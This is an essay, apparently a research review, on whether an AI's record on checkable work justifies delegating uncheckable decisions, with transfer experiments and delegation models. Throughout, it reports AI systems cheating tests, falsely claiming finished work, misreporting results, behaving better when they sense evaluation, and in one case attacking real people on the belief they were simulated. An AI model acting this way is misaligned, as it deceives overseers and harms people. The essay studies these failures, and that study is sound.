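The comparison between weakly and strongly checked versions of an AI bears most directly on whether trust carries over to uncheckable work. If the weakly checked version does nearly as well on hard tasks, its good work probably doesn't depend on someone being able to catch its mistakes.

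Testing an AI on long projects is feasible. An AI working at 50 times human speed would do about four years of one person's work in a one-month trial, and about 21 years' worth in five months. Evaluating the result is harder. Experts might need many months or even years, because judging messy conceptual work can take almost as long as doing it.

Greenblatt expects the testing to be "a huge mess" if developers have only a few months for it. His plan assumes that developers have separately dealt with scheming and with AIs that behave differently because they know they are being tested.

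### Experiments on whether skill carries over

Because researchers can't directly measure how well an AI does on work that nobody can evaluate, they can instead measure transfer between tasks they know how to score. In Carlsmith's example, they train an AI on physics problems of difficulty 1 and test it on problems of difficulty 2. Success is some evidence that the AI would also do well on problems of difficulty 3, which they can't grade.

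In a similar experiment, described in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, including its mistakes. On standard language tasks, with an improved training method, GPT-4 came close to the level of GPT-3.5, well above its teacher. Transfer was weakest on the task that depended most on human judgment, which was predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. On that task, ordinary training usually closed only about 10% of the gap between the teacher and a strong model trained on good data.

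Peter Hase and colleagues, in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), found that models trained on easy questions often did as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. The hard questions still had known answers, though.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on questions with exact answers carries over to open-ended ones. They gave versions of a small open model the same amount of training on different questions. For some versions, software checked the final answers to maths problems. For others, a reward model (a separate AI that predicts which answers people would prefer) scored each whole response. The last two columns of the table show how often an AI judge preferred the model's open-ended answers to those of a fixed competitor.

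| Training | Maths test (MATH500) | Programming test (HumanEval) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Maths, with exact checking | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Maths, with a reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Half maths and half chat, with a reward model | 78.6% | 81.1% | 54.0% | 76.6% |
| Chat, with a reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

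Training on checkable maths improved the open-ended answers 45% as much as chat training did on AlpacaEval, and 71% as much on Arena-Hard. More training on checkable questions doesn't seem to close the gap. Another model of the same size, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects, scored only 30.3% on AlpacaEval and 65.0% on Arena-Hard.

Transfer was stronger in the other direction, from chat to maths. The model trained on chat nearly matched the maths-trained model on MATH500, even though its training did not compare its answers with correct ones. On the hardest competition problems, it scored 11.7%, against 14.3% for the maths-trained model. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may recognise some correct reasoning.

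The comparison probably favours chat training, because the reward model and the judge both select for answers that people like. Some of the improvement may also come from a raw model learning to answer requests properly. And a chat answer is much easier to judge than a ten-year research plan. Bowkis and colleagues similarly argue that AI does well at writing partly because people can give it reliable feedback.

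Other experiments show that transfer is uneven even between checkable subjects. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on maths improved puzzle-solving but often made programming worse. Training on programming lowered a raw model's scores on most other tasks but raised the scores of a model that had already learned to follow instructions. Some of the losses came from badly formatted answers that the grading software couldn't read, so the lower scores overstate the loss of ability.

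*Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) describes models that learned to pick the best of several proposed solutions. Training on maths also made them better at picking programs, but training on programs helped little with maths. One suggested reason is that software tests are less reliable than checks on maths answers.

Larger models can transfer skills to longer work. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that training Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 programming tasks raised its scores on six outside benchmarks by 4.7 to 20 percentage points. On projects that take several hours, it completed five in 20, up from one. But training had rewarded every new habit, and software could check all the work. This is good evidence for extending an AI's authority from short programming jobs to longer ones, but much weaker evidence about choosing diseases.

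Developers can also try to train AI on uncheckable work by using an AI judge or a rubric, which is a list of criteria for scoring an answer. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that standard AI judges, and even AI-written rubrics, underrated expert human writing relative to fluent AI prose. An AI trained on those scores would learn to write worse, and more training wouldn't help, as with the grader that prefers longer answers.

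### Honesty when the task gets hard

These experiments measure skill, so they leave open whether an AI that reports its work honestly when the work goes well also does so when it fails. Bowkis and colleagues cite evidence from early 2026 that honesty gets worse on harder tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time when given impossible programming tasks. GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed an impossible task in 29% of attempts. An AI can therefore build a record of honest work on tasks within its abilities and become less honest when given harder ones.

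A model that cheats less on a test may not be more honest overall. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts on a benchmark designed to tempt it, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. When the grading software flagged some of Fable's solutions as cheating, peralice first suspected a fault in the software because Fable's explanations sounded so honest. But Fable had misreported the numbers used in its code. Peralice, a specialist in AI cheating, nearly believed the explanations even though the work could be checked, and tentatively concludes that Fable lies and overstates its results about as often as Opus 5.5 does.

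This kind of dishonesty can spread between tasks even when it doesn't come from a hidden plan. Carlsmith cites a finding that models trained to write insecure code became misaligned in other ways. If bad behavior can spread from programming to unrelated work, good behavior may too, though the finding doesn't show that it does.

### Good behaviour under test

Shared aims are the hardest to establish, because an AI with different aims may have reason to behave well while people are deciding how much to trust it. It can behave well selectively only if it can tell when people are watching. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* that a simple classifier could distinguish tests from real use from the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B alone. That activity therefore contained information about the difference, whether or not the model acted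 on it.

Recent models often mention that they might be under evaluation. In one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that help people monitor AI are weakening.

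A model can consider that it might be in a test without behaving differently as a result. Anthropic looked for internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice, and found them in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says little about how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

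Some experiments suggest that models look better than they are when they know they are being tested. Peralice added one line to the start of a task, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and this comparison used a single kind of task, so the exact figures matter less than the difference between the models. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports similar results from Apollo Research, which tests AI for deception. Covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers removed a model's awareness of the test, and less common when they added it.

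Awareness that it may be in a test can also make an AI behave worse. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test by tampering with software. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. An AI's answers to questions about right and wrong are therefore a poor substitute for observing its behaviour.

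Newer models behaved better in such tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Better training would make the models safer everywhere, while greater awareness might improve only the test results.

A track record from ordinary work partly avoids this problem, because the AI has no reason to think real work is a test. But an AI that can recognise a test may also learn to recognise which real tasks people check. It could then be careful with code patches, which always go through automated tests, and careless with research plans that nobody evaluates.

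### What would show that trust carries over

A convincing experiment would need tasks that are hard for the AI's supervisors to check but that someone else can score. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having non-specialists supervise the AI on specialist work and specialists grade it afterwards. They also suggest using projects completed after the AI's training data ends, as Vivalt did.

They would then have to see how the AI's performance changes as checking gets harder. The table gives invented figures for the share of reports in which each of two AIs made a false claim about its own work.

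| Expert time needed to check a report | First AI | Second AI |
|---|---|---|
| An hour | 4% | 1% |
| A day | 4% | 2% |
| A week | 5% | 5% |
| A month | 4% | 12% |

A company that looked only at easily checked reports would give more authority to the second AI, although the first is more trustworthy on reports that take a month to check. Trust carries over when an AI's figures stay level from row to row, even if another AI's figures start out better. Establishing the difference in the last row would take about 180 reports from each AI, and checking them would take 15 years of expert time per AI. A large AI company could afford that. If each check took a year instead of a month, the same comparison would take 180 years of expert time per AI.

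For trust to carry over, an AI trained only on checkable work should do nearly as well on hard-to-check projects as one that specialists trained directly on such projects. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, training on checkable work produced 29% to 55% less improvement than direct training, although the model was tiny by current standards. The AI's calibration should also hold, so that conclusions it calls 80% likely are right about 80% of the time, however hard they are to check.

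Good behaviour would be evidence about the AI's aims only if the AI behaved equally well whether or not it believed anyone would check. Researchers could test this by strengthening and weakening the AI's awareness of the test and comparing its conduct, as in the experiments Hobbhahn describes. They should also use the results of shorter projects to predict those of month-long ones before looking at them, because a correct prediction would show that they understand how the AI's behaviour changes.

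Extending trust from projects that take a month to check to projects that nobody can check would still be an extrapolation. To support it, Bowkis and colleagues propose either developing a theory of how AI generalises that can predict its behaviour, or breaking uncheckable work into pieces that people can judge. But some pieces of a safety assessment would still be matters of judgment on which experts disagree, and someone would have to work out how much the uncertainties in different pieces depend on one another.

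## Whether delegating the checkable decisions first still makes sense

An organisation that delegates the checkable decisions first gets some useful work done safely and hopes to learn whether it can trust the AI with harder ones. Experiments on transfer only partly support that hope. The organisation therefore has to decide how long to wait before delegating the harder decisions, and whether a different order would be better.

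### Splitting a task until someone can check each part

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a detailed version of delegating checkable decisions first, in which an AI agent's authority grows with its track record. A new agent would start under spending caps and mandatory oversight, then work with little intervention once it had built a strong record.

Under a proposed rule called contract-first decomposition, nobody delegates a task without a precise way to check the result. If the result is too subjective, costly or complex to check, the system keeps splitting the task into smaller parts until an available method, such as an automated test or a formal proof, can check each part. Some parts may go to people instead of AI.

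Suppose a company wants an AI to plan its entry into a foreign market. Nobody can quickly check the whole plan, but an accountant can check a list of import taxes, suppliers can confirm the shipping costs, and a lawyer can review a draft contract. The company can test a demand forecast by selling in one city for three months. It still has to decide whether to enter the market, and splitting that decision into smaller parts doesn't make it easier to check.

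Splitting a plan into parts and checking each one separately also misses how well the parts fit together. In the earlier example from Van den Steen's model, checking a choice on its own would cover only an eleventh of its value, because the rest came from how it fit with other choices. Checking the fit means comparing the parts with each other, and a plan with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs to compare.

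Even when the rule works, following it takes effort. Tomašev and colleagues accept that for small, simple tasks, the negotiating and checking can take more effort than the task is worth. Their framework is a design, so it doesn't measure how often splitting a task succeeds.

### Three charges against the order

Critics of delegating the checkable decisions first argue that this order captures little value, that people learn nothing from the early steps about the later ones, and that it gives no guidance on the decisions that matter most.

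The objection about value is mostly an objection to waiting. A company can delegate both invoices and strategy, so it can keep the gains from checkable work either way. By delegating the checkable decisions first, it forgoes the gains from the harder ones in the meantime. If an AI would gain the company 100 a year on those harder decisions, waiting two years loses 200, however much the checkable work is worth. Waiting also looks worse as fewer checkable decisions remain to delegate, because the main benefit left is evidence.

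One objection to delegating the checkable decisions first is that an AI's success on them may not show how well it would handle the others. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Suppose one AI succeeds at 990 of 1,000 easy tasks and 5 of 10 hard ones, and another succeeds at 495 of 500 easy tasks and 400 of 500 hard ones. The first has the better overall record, 98.5% against 89.5%, even though it succeeds at only 50% of its hard tasks and the second succeeds at 80%.

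They propose replacing the single score with a separate credential for each kind of work. This would expose the first AI's weakness, but nobody can issue a credential for work that nobody can check. They would also lower an agent's reputation when an old mistake comes to light, but this doesn't help with mistakes that stay hidden. Neither remedy would catch an AI that does six-month tasks safely but plans to defect once people ask it to build its successor, a case imagined by one contributor to the discussion of *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*.

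The objection about silence is correct if the order is only a ranking, since a ranking doesn't determine when to delegate the last items, or whether to delegate them at all. Contract-first decomposition fills this gap by leaving them with people. But Tomašev and colleagues elsewhere allow hard-to-check work, such as open-ended research, to go to highly trusted agents or to agents under expensive supervision. The company then needs a basis for that trust, which leads back to the objection about learning.

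### A five-year example

Suppose a company could delegate a class of decisions that nobody can check. If the AI is sound, meaning that it has good judgment on these decisions and shares the company's aims, delegating gains 100 a year compared with leaving them to people. If the AI is unsound, delegating loses 300 a year, and nobody notices. When the chance of unsoundness is *p*, the average result per year is

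100(1 − *p*) − 300*p* = 100 − 400*p*.

This is positive only if *p* is below 25%, and the company thinks *p* is 30%. It is planning for the next five years. It can delegate now, never delegate, or spend two years watching the AI do checkable work and then decide.

| Plan | Chance of unsoundness when delegation starts | Years of delegation | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate at once | 30% | 5 | −100 |
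| Delegate after two years, if the record is informative | 10% | 3 | +180 |
| Delegate after two years, if the record is uninformative | 30% | 3 | −60 |
| Never delegate | – | 0 | 0 |

Two good years on checkable work make it worth delegating the harder decisions if they lower the chance of unsoundness from 30% to 10%, but not if they leave it at 30%. Starting with checkable decisions therefore helps the company move on to harder ones only if good results on checkable work are evidence that the AI is sound on harder work too.

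The figure of 180 applies only after the company has seen a good record, and it may not see one. Suppose a sound AI always produces a good record. For such a record to lower the chance of unsoundness from 30% to 10%, about 26% of unsound AIs must produce one too. The company then has a 78% chance of seeing a good record, so at the start the plan is worth about 78% of 180, or 140.

Transfer doesn't have to be strong to be useful. If checkable work would expose half of all unsound AIs, a good record lowers the chance of unsoundness to about 18%, and the plan is worth 75 at the start. The plan has some value as long as the work would expose more than 22% of unsound AIs. The two years would be useless as a test of an AI that behaves well wherever people can check.

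The advice reverses if someone would notice the losses after a year, so that an unsound AI costs the company 300 once and then loses its authority. Delegating at once is then worth 0.7 × 500 − 0.3 × 300, or 260 on average, while waiting two years for an informative record is worth only about 187. The case for waiting therefore depends on the losses staying hidden. A way to detect them within a year would be worth up to 120 to this company, the difference between 260 and 140. The company might do better to spend that money on detection than on a longer record of easy work.

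### Why delegation can jump

Workers often choose for themselves how much to delegate and how carefully to check it, whereas the example treats delegation as the company's decision. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* models a worker who can do tasks by hand, delegate them and check the results, or delegate them without checking. In the model, small changes in ability can make the worker switch between these options.

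In the paper's illustration, the worker succeeds at 75% of tasks and the AI at 65%. A success instead of a failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the institution. If the worker can't spot the AI's mistakes, delegating everything lowers the success rate by ten percentage points, so the worker loses an average of 1.4 per task but saves the effort of doing it. A worker who values that saved effort at 1.39 per task does everything by hand, while one who values it at 1.41 delegates everything and checks nothing.

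Putting the illustration's numbers into the model's formulas gives the effect on the institution. In the last two rows, the worker's cost of doing a task by hand is 1.

| What changes | What the worker does before | What the worker does after | Benefit to the institution per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worker's effort rises from 1.39 to 1.41 | Works by hand | Delegates without checking | Falls from 7.1 to 4.9 |
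| The AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70% | Works by hand | Delegates without checking | Falls from 7.2 to 6.2 |
| The worker becomes slightly better at spotting mistakes | Works by hand | Delegates and catches about 35% of mistakes | Falls from 7.2 to 7.0 |

A better AI, or a slightly better checker, can make the institution worse off even when the worker always acts sensibly. This is because the worker puts in all the effort of doing the task but bears only part of the harm if it goes wrong.

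The jump happens because the worker's gain from delegating is proportional to the share of tasks delegated. If delegating one task in a hundred is worthwhile, delegating all of them is better still. In one extension of the model, delegation becomes more burdensome as the share grows, so the worker shifts gradually from one way of working to another. Rewards for checking also help if the institution can see whether the worker has checked.

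The paper applies the model to one clinician who read 38 chest X-rays with and without AI. The clinician agreed with experts on all 14 conditions in 17 cases alone and in 15 with the AI's help, but spent about a third less time on each case with help. The AI alone did so in 14 cases. The two-case gap could easily be luck, and the paper presents the exercise as an illustration rather than a test.

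If a company delegates checkable decisions first, its record of the AI's performance may stop growing just as the AI improves. Once workers stop checking the AI's decisions, those decisions provide no evidence of how well it performs, even though someone could have checked them. Having another person check a random sample would keep the record growing.

### When an imperfect AI is good enough

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) ask how closely an AI's beliefs and aims must match a person's before delegation makes sense. They find that it depends on how much the person wants to delegate.

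Delegating every possible decision requires almost complete agreement. Even if the AI shares the person's aims, the person must totally trust its beliefs. This means that if they learn the AI expects a choice to yield at least a certain amount, they must expect at least that much too. If their aims may differ, the person must also agree with all of the AI's preferences once they learn what it believes and wants.

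Delegating one kind of decision requires much less. Suppose Alice thinks rain has a 50% chance, and someone will offer her a bet, at some price, that pays $1 if it rains. An AI will put the chance at either 60% or 40%. Alice thinks it is underconfident, and that it always rains when the AI's figure is 60% and never rains when it is 40%. If the bet costs 90 cents and the AI's figure is 60%, the AI will refuse a bet that Alice would take if she knew the figure. She still does no worse by letting it decide, because without the figure she would refuse the bet too. At any price above 60 cents or below 40 cents, the AI makes the same choice she would make alone. Between 40 and 60 cents, she does better with the AI, which then bets only when it is going to rain.

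Better information can also make up for different aims. In another of the paper's examples, a box contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225 with equal probability. Alice would lose $12.50 on average by opening it, so she leaves it shut. Bob can rule out one amount that isn't in the box, but he values a sum of money by its square root, so his choices aren't always the best ones for Alice. He opens the box only when he has ruled out −$400 or $25. Alice gains about $23 on average from his choices, so she should delegate to him if he charges less than that.

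The paper sets Bob's fee at $50 and still recommends delegation, because its score counts losses avoided and gains missed as well as money received. Judged by average payoff alone, the $50 fee would leave Alice about $27 worse off each time. The general point still holds with a smaller fee, but a company should use the score cautiously when delegating also changes what it pays.

Herrmann and colleagues add a third consideration, reach, meaning the decisions an agent can take on. If Alice can choose among only three boxes and Bob can also choose two better ones, delegating to him can be worthwhile even if he thinks exactly as she does. An AI that can assess a thousand molecules while a scientist assesses ten has the same advantage. Greater reach can also make delegation worse if it gives a badly behaved AI more harmful options.

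This supports delegating one class of decisions at a time, as in the checkable-first order. But Alice needs some idea of how accurate the AI is and what its goals are. For decisions that nobody can check, she has to infer both from the AI's other work, so the framework sets a standard for the evidence but doesn't provide any.

### Advice before authority

Rather than wait, companies could use AI on the hardest decisions now, but only as an adviser. *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, from MIT CISR, a research centre on business technology, recommends this for decisions that are both ambiguous and risky. Its example is One NZ, a New Zealand telecoms company where AI agents analyse the network and recommend how to manage its power use, and people decide. The advice is based on 30 interviews with executives at nine companies, which show how those companies divide decisions between AI and people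 but not whether another division would work better.

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) wants AI to succeed at lower-stakes decisions, such as running a company, and then advise on high-stakes ones for a period before it gets authority over them. Running a company would be a slow test, because it takes a long time to tell a good chief executive from a lucky one.

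Taking advice from an AI lets people reject a plan with an obvious flaw and get some of the value early. But it doesn't make the results easier to check. If nobody can tell whether entering a market was wise, two years of advice on market entry won't produce a track record. People who know much less than the AI also can't reliably tell which advice to follow, and if they follow all of it, they have delegated the decision.

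The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this problem in *Case C‑634/21* (2023). A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay. SCHUFA refused to explain in detail how it had calculated her score. It said it only supplied information and its clients made the decisions. European law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, so it mattered whether the score was itself a decision.

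The court held that SCHUFA's scoring was itself a decision, because the lender relied on the scores so strongly that a low one led to refusal in almost all cases (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The German court that referred the case had also pointed out a gap in protection. If only the lender counted as making a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, and the lender couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. If a company relies on an AI adviser, there could likewise be nobody able to account for the choice.

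Approvals can become automatic even when people are supposed to check for danger. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the programming agent's requests to carry out an action. Most of those actions are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and showed each one a clearly dangerous command during a coding session, and only 143 rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in the session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other requests.

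An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring both checks would have raised the total to 943, or 89.6%. Anthropic was arguing for its own product. The testers may also have been less careful than usual because they weren't risking their own code, though the drop during a session is harder to explain that way.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. If a decision is delegated once approval stops changing the outcome, these users have nearly delegated the individual commands but still decide on the plans. This is encouraging for strategic advice, which arrives rarely and in large pieces. Tomašev and colleagues similarly suggest asking reviewers for more effort on critical or uncertain decisions and less on routine ones, so that constant requests don't wear them out. But a user who rejects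 a plan often knows what the program should do, and a board may have no comparable knowledge when it reviews a ten-year strategy.

An adviser can also steer people by choosing which options to present. Park (2026) argues in *Behavioural feasible set* that an AI that does this and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority, even while managers keep the right to sign off. Park compared a Llama model before and after the training that developers use to instil values such as honesty and safety. After the training, the model was much less able to change its recommendation, even when the business situation justified a change. A company that buys AI advice may therefore get advice shaped by some of the developer's priorities. Comparing systems from different developers would reveal some of these priorities, but not those the developers share.

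*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a middle option between letting an AI advise and letting it decide. An organisation gives the AI's recommendation a weight and adjusts that weight according to risk and outside evidence rather than the AI's stated confidence. For example, if a shop's planners want to order 100 coats and the AI recommends 140, a 25% weight for the AI leads to an order of 110. This method suits quantities better than yes-or-no choices, such as whether to enter a market, because those can't be averaged. Without outside evidence, the organisation has no good reason to raise the weight.

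### Reversible trials of hard decisions

A company can also delegate a few hard decisions early, on a scale small enough that it can undo them. One NZ introduces its customer-service agents to small groups of customers and checks the results before expanding. Its leaders decided that an agent must never give a customer the wrong price, and a small trial can reveal that kind of error.

In the five-year example, the company could delegate a tenth of the decisions for the first year. With a 30% chance that the AI is unsound, this loses 2 on average, instead of the 20 it would lose by delegating all of them. But if nobody can detect the losses, the company learns nothing from the trial. Suppose a thorough investigation could establish whether the AI was sound, but is too expensive to carry out on every decision, and investigating the trial costs 20. If the company then delegates everything for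 the remaining four years only if the AI is sound, the plan is worth 0.7 × 400 − 20 − 2, or 258 on average. Waiting for a record on easier work is worth 140.

Such trials are least useful for decisions that take many years to show results or that are impossible to investigate. A small trial may also turn out differently from the full decision. For example, a rival may ignore a company that sells in one city but cut its prices when that company expands nationwide. And some strategic decisions, such as merging with a competitor, can't be tried on a small scale.

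### Ordering by undetected loss

Another option is to stop ranking decisions by how easy they are to check and to compare the possible gain from delegating with the loss that could go unnoticed. If a sound AI gains *G* and an unsound one causes an undetected loss of *L*, delegating pays on average when the chance that the AI is sound is above

*L*/(*G* + *L*).

Here are some invented figures for a drug company.

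| Decision | Ease of checking | Gain if the AI is sound | Undetected loss if it isn't | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering routine emails | Easy | 40 | 10 | 20% |
| Choosing early research ideas | Hard | 100 | 50 | 33% |
| Choosing which markets to enter | Hard | 100 | 300 | 75% |
| Setting safety limits for a trial | Hard | 20 | 2,000 | 99% |

A checkable-first order would group the last three together. Ordering by the consequences of a mistake separates them, because a poor research idea mostly wastes money and time, while a poor safety limit could injure patients. This second order would let the company delegate some hard-to-check decisions early, which partly answers the objection about value.

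*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) describes a similar rule for individual actions. The AI may act alone only if it is probable enough that it has understood the request, has adequate evidence, is following the right procedure and has the institution's permission. The required probability rises with the severity of the action. In borderline cases the AI must ask, and when the probability is lower still, it must pass the decision to someone else or do nothing. MIT CISR's scheme also separates risk from ambiguity. It lets AI handle well-defined but risky decisions under strict limits, and lets people experiment with AI on ambiguous decisions where mistakes do little harm.

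The weakness of this order is that someone has to estimate a loss that nobody would observe. If the true loss from choosing markets badly were 900 instead of 300, the confidence needed would rise from 75% to 90%, and the company might never discover that its estimate was wrong. The company still needs evidence that the AI is sound, but it can use the rule to identify where weak evidence is enough and save its most expensive tests for decisions like the safety limits.

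Under any of these orders, companies may be tempted to delegate some decisions before their turn because, as Redwood Research notes, avoiding delegation becomes less competitive as AI improves.

### Keeping some decisions human

People could also decide never to delegate certain decisions, whatever record the AI builds up. This prevents the AI from causing an undetected loss on those decisions, but people give up more by refusing as the evidence that the AI is reliable improves. In the five-year example, a company that became 95% confident in its AI would give up 80 a year on average by refusing to delegate.

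Bentham's Bulldog argues that permanently refusing to delegate to AI would be a serious mistake for society, because future AI could be wiser, more intelligent and much faster than people, and people who stay in charge may make terrible moral errors. One objection is that delegating would take power away from humans. The blogger replies that representative democracy also hands power to others, and that the quality of decisions may matter more than who makes them. The proposal has demanding conditions, including that there is strong evidence the AI isn't scheming and that the AI is willing to change its values after reflection.

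The comparison with democracy leaves out an important safeguard, that voters can remove a government at the next election. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that a full handover would eventually give AI control of the legal system, and people might then have no way to take power back. Leaving a decision to humans for another ten years is usually easier to reverse. But if people used those years to start a war or lock in a bad constitution, a later handover couldn't undo it.

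Even a temporary rule against delegating a decision can be useful. A company could keep its choice of research priorities human until it has a good way to test AI on them, then reconsider. In the meantime, it would have to make sure that its people stayed capable of choosing well. Tomašev and colleagues suggest occasionally giving people tasks that the AI could have done, to keep them in practice. Without that practice, people may lose the experience they need to make the hardest decisions well.
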